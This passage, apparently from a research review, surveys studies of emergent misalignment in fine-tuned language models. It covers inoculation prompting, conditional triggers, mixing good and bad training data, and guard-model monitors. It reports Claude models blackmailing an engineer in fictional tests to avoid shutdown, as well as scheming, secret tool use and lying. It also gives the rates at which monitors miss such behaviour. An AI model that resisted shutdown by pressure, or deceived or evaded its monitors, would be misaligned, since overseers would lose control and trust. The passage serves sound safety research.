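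The format of the training data also affected how misaligned the models became. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to people seeking advice. Training on the code format produced less misalignment than training on the same content as advice, with an average drop of 52.5%. The test questions were ordinary conversation, which is closer to the advice format.

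When Li's group instead instructed models to be evil, without any fine-tuning, distance was barely correlated with misbehaviour (−0.08 on average). This is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning completely changes a model's character, but not against the idea that the associations come from pretraining. The distances that predicted misbehaviour after fine-tuning were measured in the model before fine-tuning, so its existing representations must have influenced how far the misbehaviour would spread. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that activity in the pretrained model could predict which questions would later get misaligned answers.

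Distance only partly explains the misbehaviour. Rephrasing a question or adding random tokens to the end of it sometimes greatly changed the amount of misbehaviour, and distance did not reliably predict these changes.

Results from Li and colleagues also show that different narrow datasets can lead to different broad solutions, rather than to one general solution. Soligo's group had earlier found that models trained on different harmful datasets developed nearly the same internal direction for misalignment, meaning the average difference in activity between misaligned and aligned answers. In one model, however, Li's group found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, where 1 would mean identical, and of −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its rate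 of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

A direct test of the pretraining explanation has to change what the model learned before fine-tuning. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) came close to this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They studied a different failure, in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, and the researchers suspected that when a model had to use tools and act by itself, it relied on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction.

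Researchers gave a pretrained model further training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories, none about blackmail, in which AIs behave well. After the same kind of general chat training, the rate of blackmail was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. This shows that text about how AIs behave can change what a model does in quite different situations. The result is weaker evidence about emergent misalignment, because the researchers did not fine-tune these models on insecure code, and they added the new text to ordinary pretraining instead of replacing part of it.

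### Changing what the examples imply

The educational control suggests that developers could prevent emergent misalignment by giving the model an innocent, or at least local, explanation for the bad behaviour in its training data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a simple version. During fine-tuning, the researchers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code, then test the model without it. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

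The training answers are the same with and without the instruction, so the difference in behaviour comes from the context. An assistant told to be evil would be expected to write insecure code, so the model can fit the examples without changing how it behaves by default. This account predicts that an instruction will work better if it produces the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found this correlation.

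However, some prompts can still trigger the broad misbehaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that instructions such as "You are evil" do so easily, and that "You write insecure code" does so to some degree. Dubiński and colleagues found that even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could trigger it in fine-tuned GPT-4.1, although the same prompt did not do so in the original model or in one trained on secure code. They call this conditional misalignment.

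The educational dataset had a similar hidden effect. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, the original control had therefore limited broad misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data, rather than preventing it.

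It is hard to predict from a prompt's wording whether it will act as a trigger. In another of Dubiński's experiments, the training data included 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculating instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of the trained models never or almost never claimed to be Hitler. With the original instruction they nearly always did, and some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", the result depended on the random seed, and some models never claimed to be Hitler while others did in up to 90% of answers.

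*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the model's internal activity just before it answers is a better predictor. The more this activity resembles what the inoculating instruction produced in training, the more likely the old behaviour is to return. This correlation was found in one family of models and does not show that the similarity causes the behaviour.

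### Adding good examples to bad ones

Developers rarely train a model only on harmful examples, so Dubiński's group also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested each model on the standard questions, first alone and then with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, question alone | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, question alone | GPT-4.1, Python format |
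|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The helpful conversations contradicted the rule "always behave badly", but both kinds of example fit the rule "behave badly when the prompt looks like programming". The models learned something close to this second rule, which is still much broader than writing insecure code. Adding the helpful conversations made the misbehaviour harder to find with ordinary questions, but ruling out the second rule would have required examples of good behaviour in a programming format.

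The same thing happened when the good and bad examples were more alike. In a set of recipes, only the fish dishes contained poison. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The models had associated the bad behaviour with the sea in general, even in conversations unrelated to food.

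Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions in the Python format. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that such repairs can be misleading. In its experiments, a handful of good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but the speed depended largely on a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the researchers matched the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned and then aligned again, repeatedly.

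### Whether diverse safety data carries over to new cases

Narrow good data might also have broad effects, as narrow bad data can. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like those in the test, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

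A dataset of 3 million tokens did as well as the larger set of test-like scenarios, which had about 85 million, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In the smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant is never tempted to do anything wrong itself. Its success depended on having Claude rewrite every answer to follow Anthropic's principles more closely. Without this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The gain therefore seems to have come mainly from what the answers said about the reasons for good behaviour, not from the variety of situations.

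The researchers tested diversity more directly in reinforcement learning. The original training environments were mostly harmful requests with little or no background. The researchers kept the requests and added varied instructions and tool descriptions, which were never useful for the task. Behaviour in the blackmail tests and similar ones then improved slightly but significantly faster. These results come from a company's tests of its own models, and the researchers say they lack systematic evidence on how the methods work at other scales.

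Results for guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, are less consistent. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected conversations showing seven kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from their basic training set. To test one kind, they could add the other six to the training data, but an improvement might only mean that one of the six was very similar to the test.

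To allow for this, they also trained six guard models, each with one of the other kinds added, and counted how many test conversations at least one of them caught. If a single model trained on all six kinds catches more, it has learned something from the combination that the six models did not learn from the separate kinds. The table gives the results for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google.

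| Misbehaviour in the test | Caught by at least one of six separate models | Caught by one model trained on all six kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Secret use of tools | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Extreme flattery | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Manipulating the user | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Disguised harmful requests | 68.6% | 61.2% |

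Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from five other language models. In every case, training on all six kinds together improved the detection of scheming and worsened the detection of manipulation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, because each guard model may wrongly flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Six of them together could therefore flag up to 6%, and allowing more false alarms also catches more real misbehaviour. Even so, a model trained on six other kinds of misbehaviour still missed 98% of the insecure code, which was the least like the rest of the training data.
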